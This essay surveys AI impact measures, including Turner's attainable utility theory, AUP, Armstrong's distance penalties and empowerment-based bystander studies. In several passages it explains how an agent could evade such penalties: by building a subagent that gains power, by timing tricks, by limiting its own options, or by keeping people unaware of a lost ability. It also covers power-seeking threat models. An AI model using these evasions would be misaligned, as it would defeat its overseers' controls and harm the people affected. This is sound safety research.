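Turner replied that neither case felt impactful to him and that both felt like learning a new fact. He added that his examples had worked for the twenty or so people he had shown the first part of the series, but that other minds might differ.

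He also agreed with a commenter who suspected that the central claim was a tautology. He thought it was still worth stating because almost all earlier writing on impact had not acknowledged that we want an AI to leave us able to get what we want.

That defence weakens the earlier steps of the argument. If someone shaken by the loss of the alien planet is, by definition, feeling something other than impact, then the examples of stars and locked rooms only illustrate the definition and don't support it. "Impact" now means a change in ability, and Turner still has to show that a penalty should measure this change.

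### Why start from the word "impact"?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner for AXRP, asked why Turner preferred to analyse the English word "impact". He suggested that researchers who want to build a low-impact AI should instead collect situations in which an AI might do something undesirably drastic, find what those situations have in common, and turn that into a theory.

Turner answered that starting from intuitions was mostly a way of presenting the ideas. He said people's intuitions about impact happen to be clear and lead to what designers want, an AI that can still carry out decent plans but has no incentive to drastically reduce people's attainable utilities. If the intuitions had been misleading, he would have started elsewhere, perhaps from test cases. He also thought test cases can confuse a discussion when people haven't yet agreed on the aim. For example, somebody may insist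 that a low-impact agent must behave a certain way just because safe agents generally do.

The gridworld experiments support Filan on an important point, because they revealed mistakes that thinking about locked rooms and lost memories would not have. Turner's definition of impact as a change in ability doesn't specify which situation to compare with. With the wrong baseline, agents penalised for changes in attainable utility still took the sushi or put the vase back on its belt. As a commenter on *Attainable Utility Theory* observed, defining impact doesn't determine how an agent should behave to minimise it. But Turner is right that test cases need an agreed aim, because somebody must decide what counts as passing.

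### Does the measure need human values?

The commenter riceissa raised a practical difficulty. If impact is a change in people's ability to get what they want, an AI needs a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to know which acts have a high impact. Without it, the AI would either do nothing or make many mistakes. A distance between states seems easier to calculate. The commenter was also unsure what the theory would add to safety if researchers did succeed in teaching AI systems human values.

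Barnett replied that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong goal might cause a catastrophe, but slightly wrong auxiliary goals might still give a good enough measure of impact. He cited the AUP paper's finding that agents tended to stay able to pursue the correct goal even when it was not among their auxiliary goals.

Turner agreed, but said that the approach he favoured wouldn't require any progress in teaching AI systems human values. His theory explained why people find things impactful, but wasn't yet a plan for what to build. Because it is hard for an AI to work out its impact on people, he suggested asking why AI systems with goals would have a reason to harm us, and whether they would have the same reason to harm Pebblehoarders. If the reason is that gaining power helps with almost any goal, a penalty on gaining power could protect both without anyone having to describe what either wants.

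This makes the proposal more practical, but it also weakens the connection between the last two steps of Turner's argument. A penalty on the AI's own power only indirectly measures the loss of ability that he identifies with impact on people. Distance is also an indirect measure, so the choice between them depends on how well each one works. Whether either can work without any reference to human values is a separate question.

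### Armstrong on change as the wider idea

In an online exchange, Armstrong and Turner disagreed about how to describe the field. Armstrong said that "amount of change to the world" was the broader term because it covered more of the proposed methods. Turner saw the appeal of a term that covered past work, but he didn't think the average proposal should determine the goal of the research. He would explain that goal in terms of what impact is, and he expected proposals to succeed to the extent that they penalised behaviour that destroys people's ability to get what they want.

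Armstrong and Turner are partly answering different questions, since Armstrong describes what impact measures have in common and Turner describes what they are for. Their views on the purpose are close. Armstrong and Levinstein write that they are really interested in "no important impact". They say it matters little if the atoms that make up the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been, but a lot if an AI escapes and eliminates everyone. Their method uses change as evidence of important change, much as a smoke alarm uses smoke as evidence of fire, so the fact that some changes are harmless is not an objection to it.

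If an AI rearranged the stars in Turner's example, nobody would lose any ability. But designers would want to know that an AI had so much power, as with Armstrong's example of a warmer Venus. So a good penalty may still count the rearrangement, even if Turner is right that the stars don't matter to anyone.

The smoke alarm comparison is less helpful for small changes that matter, because missing a real fire is worse than raising a false alarm. If locking someone in a room barely changes the listed variables, a distance penalty will permit it unless the designers gave enough weight to a variable for the locked door. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on a very long list of variables to make such gaps rare. Turner's locked room example shows why a long list may not be enough, since one changed variable among billions has to count for a lot.

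A participant in the same exchange went further than Turner, claiming that only other agents' evaluations can measure change. That goes too far, because Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas define a distance between forecasts without using anyone's evaluation of them. People's concerns affect the measure when someone chooses the variables.

### Distance in the agent's own model

Ricardo Meneghin, commenting on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, questioned whether rearranging the stars is a huge change. It is if we compare complete descriptions of the universe, but that would take an infinitely powerful computer. Real agents use an internal representation of the world, and a useful agent gives no weight to the air it displaces as it moves, because the air doesn't affect its goals. Meneghin expected such a representation to match our own sense of what matters fairly closely.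 If an AI considers people so important that it might need to kill them to reach its goal, people must carry a lot of weight in its model, and distance in that model would be a useful impact measure with no extra work.

This answers the objection about stars and explains how a distance could ignore air molecules without a designer excluding them. It is also most persuasive in the most dangerous cases, because an AI can't plan to overpower people without representing them in some detail.

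But the weights would reflect what matters to the AI's goal, which may not be what matters to people. Suppose the robot's task is to dust the hall, and it weights each feature of the house by how much that feature can affect its score. Dust in the hall gets 10, the resident gets 2 only because they can stand in the way, and everything else gets 0. Dusting the hall, as the robot should, then produces a distance of 10, while shutting the resident in the study for good produces a distance of at most 2. Locking an empty study has no impact.

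Side effects are a particular problem for this proposal. An agent breaks the vase because its reward gives the vase no value, so a measure that takes its weights from that reward will ignore the vase too. Meneghin could instead take the weights from the agent's general predictive model of the world, which would include vases and people whatever the task. But that model would also include the weather and the stars, so somebody would again have to decide how much each thing counts.

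### AUP as a distance

So far, distance and ability have looked like rivals, but mathematically each can take the form of the other.

We can treat an agent's attainable utilities as coordinates. For the hall, kitchen, garden, study and cellar, in that order, waiting puts the robot at the point (1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.9, 0), and locking the study puts it at (1, 0.9, 0.81, 0, 0). The absolute differences between these coordinates add up to 0.9, which is the AUP penalty before scaling. This sum is a standard measure of distance, sometimes called city-block distance because it is how far someone would walk between two points on a grid of streets. It is the same in both directions, and going through a third point never makes it shorter.

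The variants of the penalty differ slightly from this because they depend on the direction of the change. Scaling makes the result depend on which point is the baseline. The scaled penalty is 0.9/3.61, or 0.25, for going from the open study to the locked one, and 0.9/2.71, or 0.33, for the reverse. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it penalises locking the study but not unlocking it.

Two different houses can also map to the same point, as the original house and the repainted one do when the only goals are the five room goals. This can't happen if there is a separate goal of reaching each complete state, because an agent scores 1 for a state only if it is already there, and a discounted amount or nothing from anywhere else.

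### Any distance as a difference of scores

We can also go the other way. Let d(x, y) be any distance between two states x and y that obeys the usual rules. Then

d(x, y) = max |d(x, z) − d(y, z)|

where the maximum runs over every state z. To see why, consider the journey from x to z. It can't be longer than the journey from x to y followed by the one from y to z, so d(x, z) is at most d(y, z) plus d(x, y). The same holds with x and y exchanged. The difference between d(x, z) and d(y, z) is therefore never more than d(x, y). If z is y itself, d(y, z) is zero and the difference is exactly d(x, y).

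We can check this for the simple count of changed variables. The house after the robot has locked the study differs in two variables from the house after the robot has taken the key.

| z | Distance from the locked house to z | Distance from the house with the key taken to z | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| House after waiting | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| House after repainting | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| House after locking the study | 0 | 2 | 2 |
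| House after taking the key | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The largest difference is 2, as it should be. Now suppose each z stands for the goal of making the house as much like z as possible, scored as minus the distance to z. The distance between two houses is then the largest difference in their scores on any of these goals. So someone who defines impact as distance can also say, like Turner, that impact is a change in scores on a set of goals.

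The form of the measure therefore doesn't separate the two readings. What separates them is what the scores describe. In a distance, the score for a goal says how well the world meets that goal as it is. In the ability reading, it says how well the agent could meet the goal from here if it tried. To turn the first kind of score, u(x), into the second, A(x), we add a maximum over everything the agent could do:

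A(x) = max E[u(state reached from x)]

where the maximum runs over all policies.

Suppose the only goal we consider is to have everything in the house as it was at the start. Suppose also that the robot can put the key back, that delay carries no penalty, and that the robot has a fifth possible act, repainting the walls with paint that washes off.

| What the robot has done | Distance from the original house now | Smallest distance it could still reach |
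|---|---|---|
| Taken the key | 1 | 0 |
| Repainted ten walls, washable paint | 10 | 0 |
| Repainted ten walls, permanent paint | 10 | 10 |
| Locked the study for good | 1 | 1 |

The middle column is the same for washable and permanent paint, but the last column differs because it counts only what the robot can no longer undo. With this one goal, however, the last column doesn't reflect the robot's new access to the cellar. To detect a gain in ability, the designers need a goal that the gain would help with.

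### Where the line between them blurs

Some features of the present state describe what will be possible later. One of the house's twelve variables, for example, is whether the study door is locked "for good", meaning that nobody will be able to open it again. A designer could add more variables of this sort, such as whether the resident can reach the garden, until every variable described an ability. The measure would still be calculated as a distance between predicted worlds, but it would count only changes in what can be achieved.

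Turner proved a result that also brings the two meanings close together. In *Attainable Utility Landscape*, a later post in *Reframing Impact*, he considers worlds with a finite number of states in which each action has one certain result. If we know how well an agent could do on every possible goal from every state, we can work out which states lead to which, though not what the states are called. Knowing this for as many goals as there are states is enough. Conversely, if we know which states lead to which, we can work out how well the agent could do on every goal.

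But a change can be small in one description and large in another, even when both contain the same information. A road map with speed limits lets us calculate the travel time between any two towns. If a bridge closes, the map changes by one short line, while the travel times for thousands of journeys may double. Similarly, despite Turner's result, a distance between descriptions of the house can differ from a distance between abilities.

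### Expected scores and attainable scores

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure based on a large set of utility functions falls between the two readings. Like AUP, it compares scores on many goals, but its scores measure how well each goal is expected to turn out given what everyone is likely to do, not how well it could turn out if somebody pursued it.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the resident will use the study this week if it is unlocked, and one utility function gives a point if they do. The expected score is 0.1 without the AI and 0 if the AI locks the study, so the measured impact is 0.1. The score the resident could attain for the same goal, ignoring delay, falls from 1 to 0. The change in expected score is small because it weights the lost option by the probability that the resident would have used it. By this measure, locking someone in their home has almost no impact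 if they were going to stay there all week.

The rest of the formula partly corrects this, because it also takes the maximum over any set of other facts that is possible both with and without the AI. If the set includes the fact that the resident tries the study door on Tuesday, the expected score is 1 without the AI and 0 with it. The measured impact then rises from 0.1 to 1, which equals the change in attainable score.

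Learning that the resident tried the door differs slightly from supposing that somebody made them try it, since people may try doors only on unusual days. Armstrong and Levinstein mention causal suppositions as an alternative to ordinary conditional probabilities but set them aside for simplicity. Even with causal suppositions, the formula would register a lost ability only if the facts included an attempt to use it, so the designers would have to decide whose attempts to include.

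## Whose ability is measured

Turner's examples of locked rooms and lost memories are about people, but AUP and relative reachability both measure what the machine can do. A designer who accepts Turner's account of impact therefore needs a reason to think that limiting changes in the machine's abilities protects people's abilities. Without one, the designer has to measure them directly.

### A hatch into the study

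Suppose the house has a hatch between the hall and the study, and only the robot can open it. The robot can enter the study in one step through the hatch or the door, so locking the door permanently changes none of its five attainable utilities. The resident is also in the hall, and their attainable utilities for the same five rooms also total 3.61. If the robot doesn't open the hatch for the resident, locking the door lowers the resident's total by 0.9.

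| Act | Change for the robot | AUP penalty using the robot's abilities | Change for the resident | AUP penalty using the resident's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaint ten walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the study door | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.25 |
| Take the cellar key | +0.9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The usual penalty deters the robot from taking a key nobody else is using, but lets it shut the resident out of the study.

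Designers could add goals about the resident, such as "the resident is in the study". The robot's score for that goal would measure how well it could get the resident there, for instance by leading them. Without the hatch, locking the door would reduce the score from 0.9 to 0 and incur a penalty. With the hatch, the score would stay at 0.9 because the robot could still open the hatch and let the resident through. The penalty would then be zero, even though the resident used to enter the study whenever they liked and now depends on the robot to get in.

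*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* proves that if a machine's objective and inputs leave out what happens to a person, changing which outcomes count as harm to that person doesn't change what the machine learns. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it applies to a robot whose only auxiliary goals are about its own position. The robot would treat the study door the same way whether the resident loved the study or never went in.

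The robot's own abilities are a better guide for AUP's original purpose of keeping an agent able to do the right task after its designers corrected a faulty reward. A robot that can still get into the study can obey an order to dust it, though it can't obey an order to restore the resident's use of the door.

### From the machine's power to people's safety

In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner asks whether designers who cannot yet fully align a system with human interests can still build one that has limited impact and doesn't seek power. He uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve many different goals. He had already connected limiting impact with avoiding power-seeking in *Reframing Impact*, through his catastrophic convergence conjecture.

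Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. He conjectures that when a machine's goal conflicts with ours, the best way to pursue it tends to be catastrophic because gaining power helps the machine achieve it. Writing as TurnTrout, he suggests that, unless its goal is "evil", a machine has a reason to hurt us only if doing so makes it more able to achieve its own goals. If so, penalizing the machine for gaining ability would remove that reason.

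Turner derives the conjecture from two claims. One is that people who keep control over the future can still get much of what they want, because with enough time, energy and competence they can build something better. The other is that a machine's only realistic reason to take this control away is to gain power to pursue its own goal.

The claim about control is plausible for humanity as a whole. Turner tests it on an event that traumatises all humans and leaves other agents unaffected, and answers that the traumatised people would also lose power, because they would be less able to survive or build things. But particular people can lose a great deal while humanity keeps control of its future. The resident's study does not affect who controls the world, so the conjecture does not protect the resident.

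The claim about machines depends on power being useful for almost any goal and on there not being enough for everyone. Turner's theorems suggest that power-seeking is usually optimal, though he notes that they apply only to optimal behaviour in worlds the agent can fully observe, which is unrealistic for actual systems. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such theorems establish. He also mentions that a critic could separate notions of disempowerment and ask whether the most worrying kinds will ever happen.

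Turner shows why agents would compete for power by imagining two agents that are each rewarded for drinking coffee. They have the same reward function but still compete, because each is rewarded only for the coffee it drinks itself. This is a good argument about scarce resources, but it doesn't cover the cellar key, which gives the robot a new ability at nobody's expense. Penalising such gains makes the robot less useful but doesn't endanger anyone.

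Harm that brings the machine no power is a more serious problem for the argument. Turner acknowledges some cases, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war, or a machine whose goal is to hurt people. He also leaves out risks that arise because many developers deploy similar systems. The locked study is an everyday example. If a draught from the study keeps blowing dust into the hall, the robot has a reason to lock the door that is unrelated to power.

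Even if most catastrophes come from seeking power, it doesn't follow that a machine with no reason to seek power would be safe. A commenter gave the analogy of people teleported to the moon, who tend to die from lack of oxygen but would die in other ways if they were given it. Turner's conclusion requires the stronger claim that the catastrophic behaviour would no longer be optimal once it brought no power.

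When Turner finished the series in 2020, he gave the conjecture a 70 per cent chance of being true. If it was true, he gave an 85 per cent chance that penalising power gain would prevent catastrophe, so the chance of both was about 60 per cent. The 85 per cent applied to an ideal penalty that correctly identifies gains in power, and he knew that a capable machine might find ways round the actual formula.

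### Building a helper

The machine can get around the formula by building a helper, or subagent, that becomes powerful in its place. Armstrong raised this objection in a series of posts in 2020.

His *Appendix* gives the example of a robot in a long corridor that earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that robots can reach only by teleporting.

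The robot starts two moves from a glowing square and would need a third move to teleport. If the red button is worth one point and the discount factor is 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Moving one step closer to the square raises this to 0.81, and moving one step away lowers it to about 0.66. So far the penalty works, since a heavy one makes the robot zigzag down the corridor and always stay two moves from an alcove.

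Suppose the robot can build a helper from parts lying nearby. The robot's own fastest route to the red button is still to walk to the alcove, so its attainable utility stays at 0.73 throughout. The finished helper steps onto a glowing square and teleports to the blue button, which earns the robot its reward. The robot does nothing from then on. The stepwise baseline compares the robot's latest action with doing nothing. These are now the same, so the penalty is always zero.

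To calculate the builder's attainable utility, one supposes that the builder gives up its task and pursues the auxiliary goal, but treats the helper's behaviour as a fixed part of the world. In the house example, a helper built by the robot could take the cellar key and refuse ever to open the cellar for the robot. The robot's score for the cellar would stay at 0, even though the helper could now go there.

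Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that the ordinary inaction baseline restricts the helper more, because the builder's abilities must stay close to what they would have been if it had never acted. To avoid a penalty for gaining power, the builder has to give up control of the helper. If it could order the helper to the red button, the helper's nearness to the button would count toward the builder's own ability. A limit on losing power is harder to evade. If the builder can make a mobile helper only by giving up its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button itself, and its score falls unless the helper will go there on request. Armstrong's summary, *Subagents and impact measures*, concludes that helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker.

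Even with the inaction baseline, the helper can't simply press the red button. If it were heading for the button, the builder could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so the builder's score would rise. Armstrong describes the result as a weaker rule, because the helper only has to avoid actually changing something, while the builder was not supposed to gain even the power to change it. He compares this with his own "twenty billion questions", the long list of variables that an AI must not disturb.

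The machine can weaken the rule in this way without a helper. Its measured ability depends on what it could do in future, so it can lower the measurement by restricting its own future actions. Armstrong's robot incurs a penalty for walking past the red button because it could turn towards the button at any moment. If it first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past without a penalty.

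The obvious remedy, counting the helper's abilities as the builder's, would require designers to define a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling towards the blue button could do the same job. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it pursued the red button, and it makes hardly more sense to ask this of a helper programmed to move in a straight line.

Turner tried another remedy: he made the machine's own task the only auxiliary goal and penalised only gains in its ability to do that task. He reasoned that the machine couldn't get better at its task without the penalty registering the gain. Armstrong replied that the builder could avoid the penalty through timing. The builder programs the helper to hold the builder back for one turn if the helper is finished on schedule, and to start work immediately if the helper is finished one turn late. The helper then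 starts work at the same time whether the builder keeps building or pauses, so continuing to build never seems to increase the builder's ability compared with doing nothing. Turner largely accepted the objection but expected that researchers could solve the problem by changing the design.

A penalty on the resident's abilities wouldn't require anyone to identify helpers. If the study door is locked, the resident loses 0.9 whichever machine locked it, as long as the comparison extends far enough into the future to include the helper's actions. The penalty could still be vulnerable to a version of Armstrong's trick. A helper could be programmed to open the door only for a resident who had done nothing but try to enter the study since breakfast. The calculation assumes a resident who behaves this way, so the calculated loss would be small or zero, even though the real resident would find the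 door locked.

### Empowerment and the bystander

One way to measure people's abilities without listing their goals is to use empowerment. It rests on the mutual information between a person's actions and their later state, which is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a, s) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

where the sum runs over every pair of an action a and a later state s. It is measured in bits and shows how much knowing the action helps to predict the state. Suppose the resident is in the hall and is equally likely to stay, try the kitchen or try the study. If every door is open, each choice leads to a different room, and the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the study is locked, trying its door leaves the resident in the hall, and the figure falls to 0.92 bits.

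The resident could raise that last figure to 1 bit by ignoring the study door and choosing the hall and the kitchen equally often. Empowerment is this maximum, while effective empowerment is the figure for the choices a person actually makes. A resident who always goes to the kitchen out of habit has an effective empowerment of zero, even if every door is open.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use effective empowerment to study how an AI assistant that serves one person, the user, affects somebody else nearby, the bystander. They calculate the mutual information between the bystander's next H actions and the state H steps later, then add up these values over an episode, discounting later ones. If J is the expected total, bystander disempowerment is

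D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is greater than zero. Unlike AUP, D compares what a person can influence under two different assistants. It measures harm after training and does not penalize the assistant.

Yang and colleagues prove that disempowerment follows when the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user but harm the bystander sufficiently more often than the reference assistant does. Suppose it chooses such actions ten more times, the bystander loses at least 0.2 each time, and the bystander gains at most 1.5 from everything else. The bystander then loses at least 0.5 overall. The theorem only adds up gains and losses, but it explains why the outcome depends on the assistant's policy as well as on the layout of the room.

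To see how often this happens, they built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds on a five-by-five board with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal and get a new one when they reach it. Some assistants learn to maximise the user's empowerment, while others infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind is rewarded or penalised for what happens to the bystander. The table shows the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

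| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range was therefore 27 to 96 per cent. The two objectives gave significantly different results only for the assistants that could move any box. The difference was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant inferring the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant's calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so that assistant has less reason to freeze the bystander.

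In the layouts with the greatest disempowerment, it happened in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because the user didn't need that corner.

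The bystander in the corner counts as disempowered only because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. An assistant that did nothing would also have left the bystander trapped, so compared with that baseline, the trained assistant took nothing away by leaving the box alone.

Yang and colleagues don't set a minimum loss, so even a slight one seems to count toward the percentages. If a trained assistant made no real difference to the bystander, sampling error alone could make D positive in about half the layouts. The layout generator also surrounds the user with boxes at the start, which gives the assistant something to do. The experiments are good evidence that helping one person can unintentionally disempower another and that the assistant's objective matters, but they don't show how often such disempowerment would happen in homes or offices.

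A preliminary experiment rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly and the bystander's rose. Measuring people's abilities directly therefore raises the question of how much weight to give each person, which AUP avoids by measuring only the machine's abilities. The assistant would also have to know what actions are open to every bystander.

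### Reachable, but not by choice

Yang and colleagues argue that empowerment can detect harm that relative reachability and AUP would miss. A state may remain reachable only because other agents bring it about, so an assistant could reduce the influence of a bystander's actions without making any state unreachable. They did not test this argument by running either of the other measures on their worlds.

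Suppose that at every step the robot carries the resident to the hall, the kitchen or the study at random, whatever the resident tries to do. We can compare this with a resident who walks freely between those rooms.

| Measure, starting in the hall | Resident walks freely | Robot chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's effective empowerment | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Resident's reachability of the study, no discounting | 1 | 1 |
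| Resident's reachability of the study, discount factor 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Robot's ability to get the resident into the study | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The resident will eventually reach the study, so undiscounted reachability shows no loss, even though the resident has no control over getting there. Discounted reachability shows a modest loss because the wait is longer on average. The robot's own ability doesn't change, since it could take the resident straight to the study at any time. The argument is therefore correct for the usual form of AUP and for undiscounted reachability.

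But in the paper's main example, the trained assistant makes all the bystander's actions lead to the same state. If the robot always carried the resident back to the hall, the study's reachability for the resident would fall to 0, with or without discounting. A reachability measure would detect this if designers calculated it for the resident instead of the robot. Much of the advantage claimed for empowerment therefore comes from measuring the ability of the person affected.

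The experiments don't directly test that example either. The definition of disempowerment accounts for how the trained assistant responds to the bystander, but in the algorithm that estimates empowerment, every agent other than the one being measured moves at random. The trained assistant affects the estimate only through situations it has already created, for example by moving boxes or freezing the bystander. An assistant that waited for the bystander to move and then always reversed the move could therefore look harmless.

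Empowerment also doesn't measure whether someone's influence is useful to them. Suppose the robot swaps the signs on two identical doors, one to the study and one to the cellar stairs. Each door still leads to one place, so the resident's choice of door still provides 1 bit of influence. But a resident who wants the study and trusts the signs will end up on the stairs. Turner prefers his own notion of power, the ability to achieve goals in general, but that notion alone doesn't solve this problem. Assuming that the resident pursues the study as well as possible may mean assuming that they open the door marked "cellar".

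### What people believe they can do

A measure of people's abilities therefore has to account for what they know. The researcher John Wentworth raised a difficulty with this in a comment on TurnTrout's post that lists locked rooms and lost memories. People's goals are about things in their own picture of the world, so somebody who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. If u is that person's utility function and X stands for the things it refers to, a machine could preserve the attainable values of either E[u(X)], the utility the person expects, or u(X) itself.

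Preserving the expected score rewards deception. If the person can do something that convinces them that many ghosts are happy, their attainable expected score is high even though there are no ghosts. Turner agreed and added a worse case. If a person is about to drive off a cliff and will notice if they keep thinking, a machine that realises this has a reason to distract them, because noticing would lower their own estimate of what they can achieve.

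The same thing can happen in the house if the robot locks the study for good while the resident is asleep. The resident still believes they can reach the study in one step, so their believed ability stays at 0.9, but their real ability is now 0. A penalty on believed ability is 0 if the robot keeps quiet and 0.25 if it tells the resident. The robot would have the same reason to keep quiet if the lock had jammed by itself.

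Preserving u(X) itself avoids this, and its meaning is clear for the study because a real door either opens or doesn't. Wentworth raises the difficulty that some things people care about may correspond to nothing in the world. If ghosts don't exist, for example, no fact determines which acts make it easier or harder to please them. The machine needs a rule for connecting people's concepts to the world, including concepts that are partly mistaken.

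Turner accepted that the theory wasn't precise enough for designers to use people's attainable utility as an explicit objective. He presented AUP as a way to avoid this problem, but AUP goes back to measuring the machine's own abilities, so the designer still has to deal with the hatch and the helper.

Another commenter on the same post described a case in which people had to revise such a connection themselves. Landowners once owned everything above their land to an indefinite height, and nobody needed to set a limit until there were aircraft. People then changed the concept of ownership to suit their other purposes. A machine told in 1850 to preserve a landowner's ability to keep strangers off the property would have had to guess whether the property included the air above it.

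## Using impact measures in systems that act

How good an impact measure has to be, and which meaning of impact suits it, depends on the system's job. A system that flags doubtful plans for a person to judge can refer uncertain questions to that person, such as whether a landowner's property includes the air above it. A powerful system that acts on its own guess has no one to correct the guess before it acts.

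### Four jobs

An impact measure is hardest to use as a penalty in a very capable agent's objective, because the agent will search for plans that score well on the measure. Yudkowsky's Omni Test is meant for this case. Under the distance reading, the penalty covers many variables that should change when an agent takes its first steps towards control. It fails if the agent offsets its good effects, freezes the world or adopts a new world model. Under the ability reading, the agent is penalised for gaining power, which is a likely route to catastrophe, but it can get round the penalty by building a helper. An agent capable enough to need such a penalty may well be capable enough to find these loopholes.

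A faulty penalty can also make an agent worse. An AI that cures patients and then lets them die when they would have died untreated does so only because of the penalty. Some critics therefore prefer to make the agent search less hard. A quantiliser takes the plans a person might plausibly choose, ranks them, and picks at random from the best 1 per cent. It is at most 100 times as likely as the person to choose any given disastrous plan. That is reassuring if the person's chance of disaster was one in a million, but not if it was one in a thousand, when the quantiliser's could be as high as one in ten. Unlike an agent with a good penalty, a quantiliser also makes no effort to avoid accidents.

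Even a perfect impact penalty can't stop a system from choosing a plan whose task score is far too high, unless the score has a low enough upper limit, as Armstrong and Levinstein require. A penalty is therefore safer when the task has a natural end.

That makes it easier to limit the impact of a system with one bounded task, such as painting 100 cars. The designers know the workshop and can list what should stay the same. A weak machine is also unlikely to seize the instruments or hold an economy steady. A distance measure may be good enough here, though it treats moving a crate aside the same as destroying it, and it can fail with a poor baseline when the surroundings change on their own. AUP reduced side effects in SafeLife without anyone telling the agent which cells were fragile. But a penalty on changes in the machine's own abilities doesn't cover harm that leaves those abilities unchanged,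 as in the example of the locked study with a hatch.

Switching off is also a bounded task, and Yudkowsky lists safe halting among the uses of an impact measure. An agent that cared only about being off might take drastic steps to ensure that nobody ever restarted it. People may also stop an agent partway through another task. Turner's example is juggling bombs, which has little impact if a skilled juggler finishes the act but a great deal if someone disables the juggler while the bombs are in the air. A measure of distance between finished outcomes misses this danger. Under either meaning of impact, designers can detect it by predicting what would happen if the agent stopped after each step.

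The ability reading has a clearer advantage while a system is still learning its goal, since AUP's original purpose was to keep an agent able to do the right task after its designers corrected its goal. An unweighted distance penalises washable paint more than a locked study, so it discourages the easily fixed mistake more than the permanent one. A measure of lost ability penalises the permanent mistake more, provided that the machine's options resemble those its designers will later need.

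Barnett's version of this job uses a penalty that fades as the system gathers evidence about what people want. The penalty should fade with the designers' evidence rather than the system's own confidence. Suppose locking the study for good is worth 1 point if the resident wants it and −20 if they don't. Without any penalty, a robot that is 90 per cent sure expects −1.1 points and leaves the door alone. At 99 per cent, it expects 0.79 points and locks the door. A system that knows the stakes and judges its own uncertainty accurately is therefore already cautious. The penalty protects against an overconfident system, but if it fades with the system's own confidence, such a system will lose it too early.

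The least demanding use of an impact measure is as an alarm that ranks a plan's effects for human review. The impact number doesn't enter the agent's score, so nobody has to choose a weight μ, and the agent has no reason to lower the number unless its designers reward it for getting plans approved. A distance measure lists the largest predicted changes, such as ten repainted walls. An ability measure lists who could no longer do what, which is closer to what the reviewer wants to know but requires a model of those people. An alarm doesn't need a single number, so the reviewer could have both lists.

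False alarms limit this use. Yudkowsky warns that if chaos gives every plan a high score, dangerous plans won't stand out for an alarm or a veto. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 plans a day, one of them dangerous, and the alarm flags that plan along with 5 per cent of the rest. The reviewer has to read about 51 plans a day to be sure of catching it. If the alarm flags half of the harmless plans, the number rises to about 500, and the reviewer will probably stop reading carefully.

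### A measure that is objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a general objection in a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He doubted that an impact measure could be objective, meaning independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still let the agent do something useful. He made the same argument in a related exchange with Turner.

Shah's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go. In a world where people valued human superiority at Go highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values has to treat AlphaGo the same way in that world as in ours, so it either permits the catastrophe or forbids a program that is harmless in our world.

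His other example was a useless penalty. Suppose the task score can't exceed 1 and doing nothing scores 0. A flat penalty of 1.01 for doing anything else then makes every action worse than doing nothing. Turner had listed requirements for impact measures, such as working with any goal and any way of describing the world. According to the comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, this penalty meets all of them except being a natural concept.

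Shah suspected that AUP might have the same fault in practice. The version under discussion used the impact of a mild action as its unit. Suppose people accept that action, but any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off, which would reduce the utilities it can attain. If the mild action changes those utilities by 0.1 per cent and a helpful action changes them by 1 per cent, the helpful action counts as ten units of impact, and a strict limit would rule it out.

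Turner replied that an AI can win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, if only by switching it off. He didn't think human goals took the form "never lose even once", because then a single loss discovered anywhere in the past would ruin the universe forever. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with little objective impact and said he had yet to see one. He also said that nobody had found a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in some low-impact way, although AUP would rule out certain methods.

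Another commenter suggested a goal that does have the form Turner rejected: never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner doubted that people had such a goal. He conceded that impact measures don't prevent suffering inside an AI's own computations, but called this a separate problem. Still, many people would call such suffering catastrophic, and it could leave everyone outside the computer able to achieve as much as before, so it supports the second fault Shah described.

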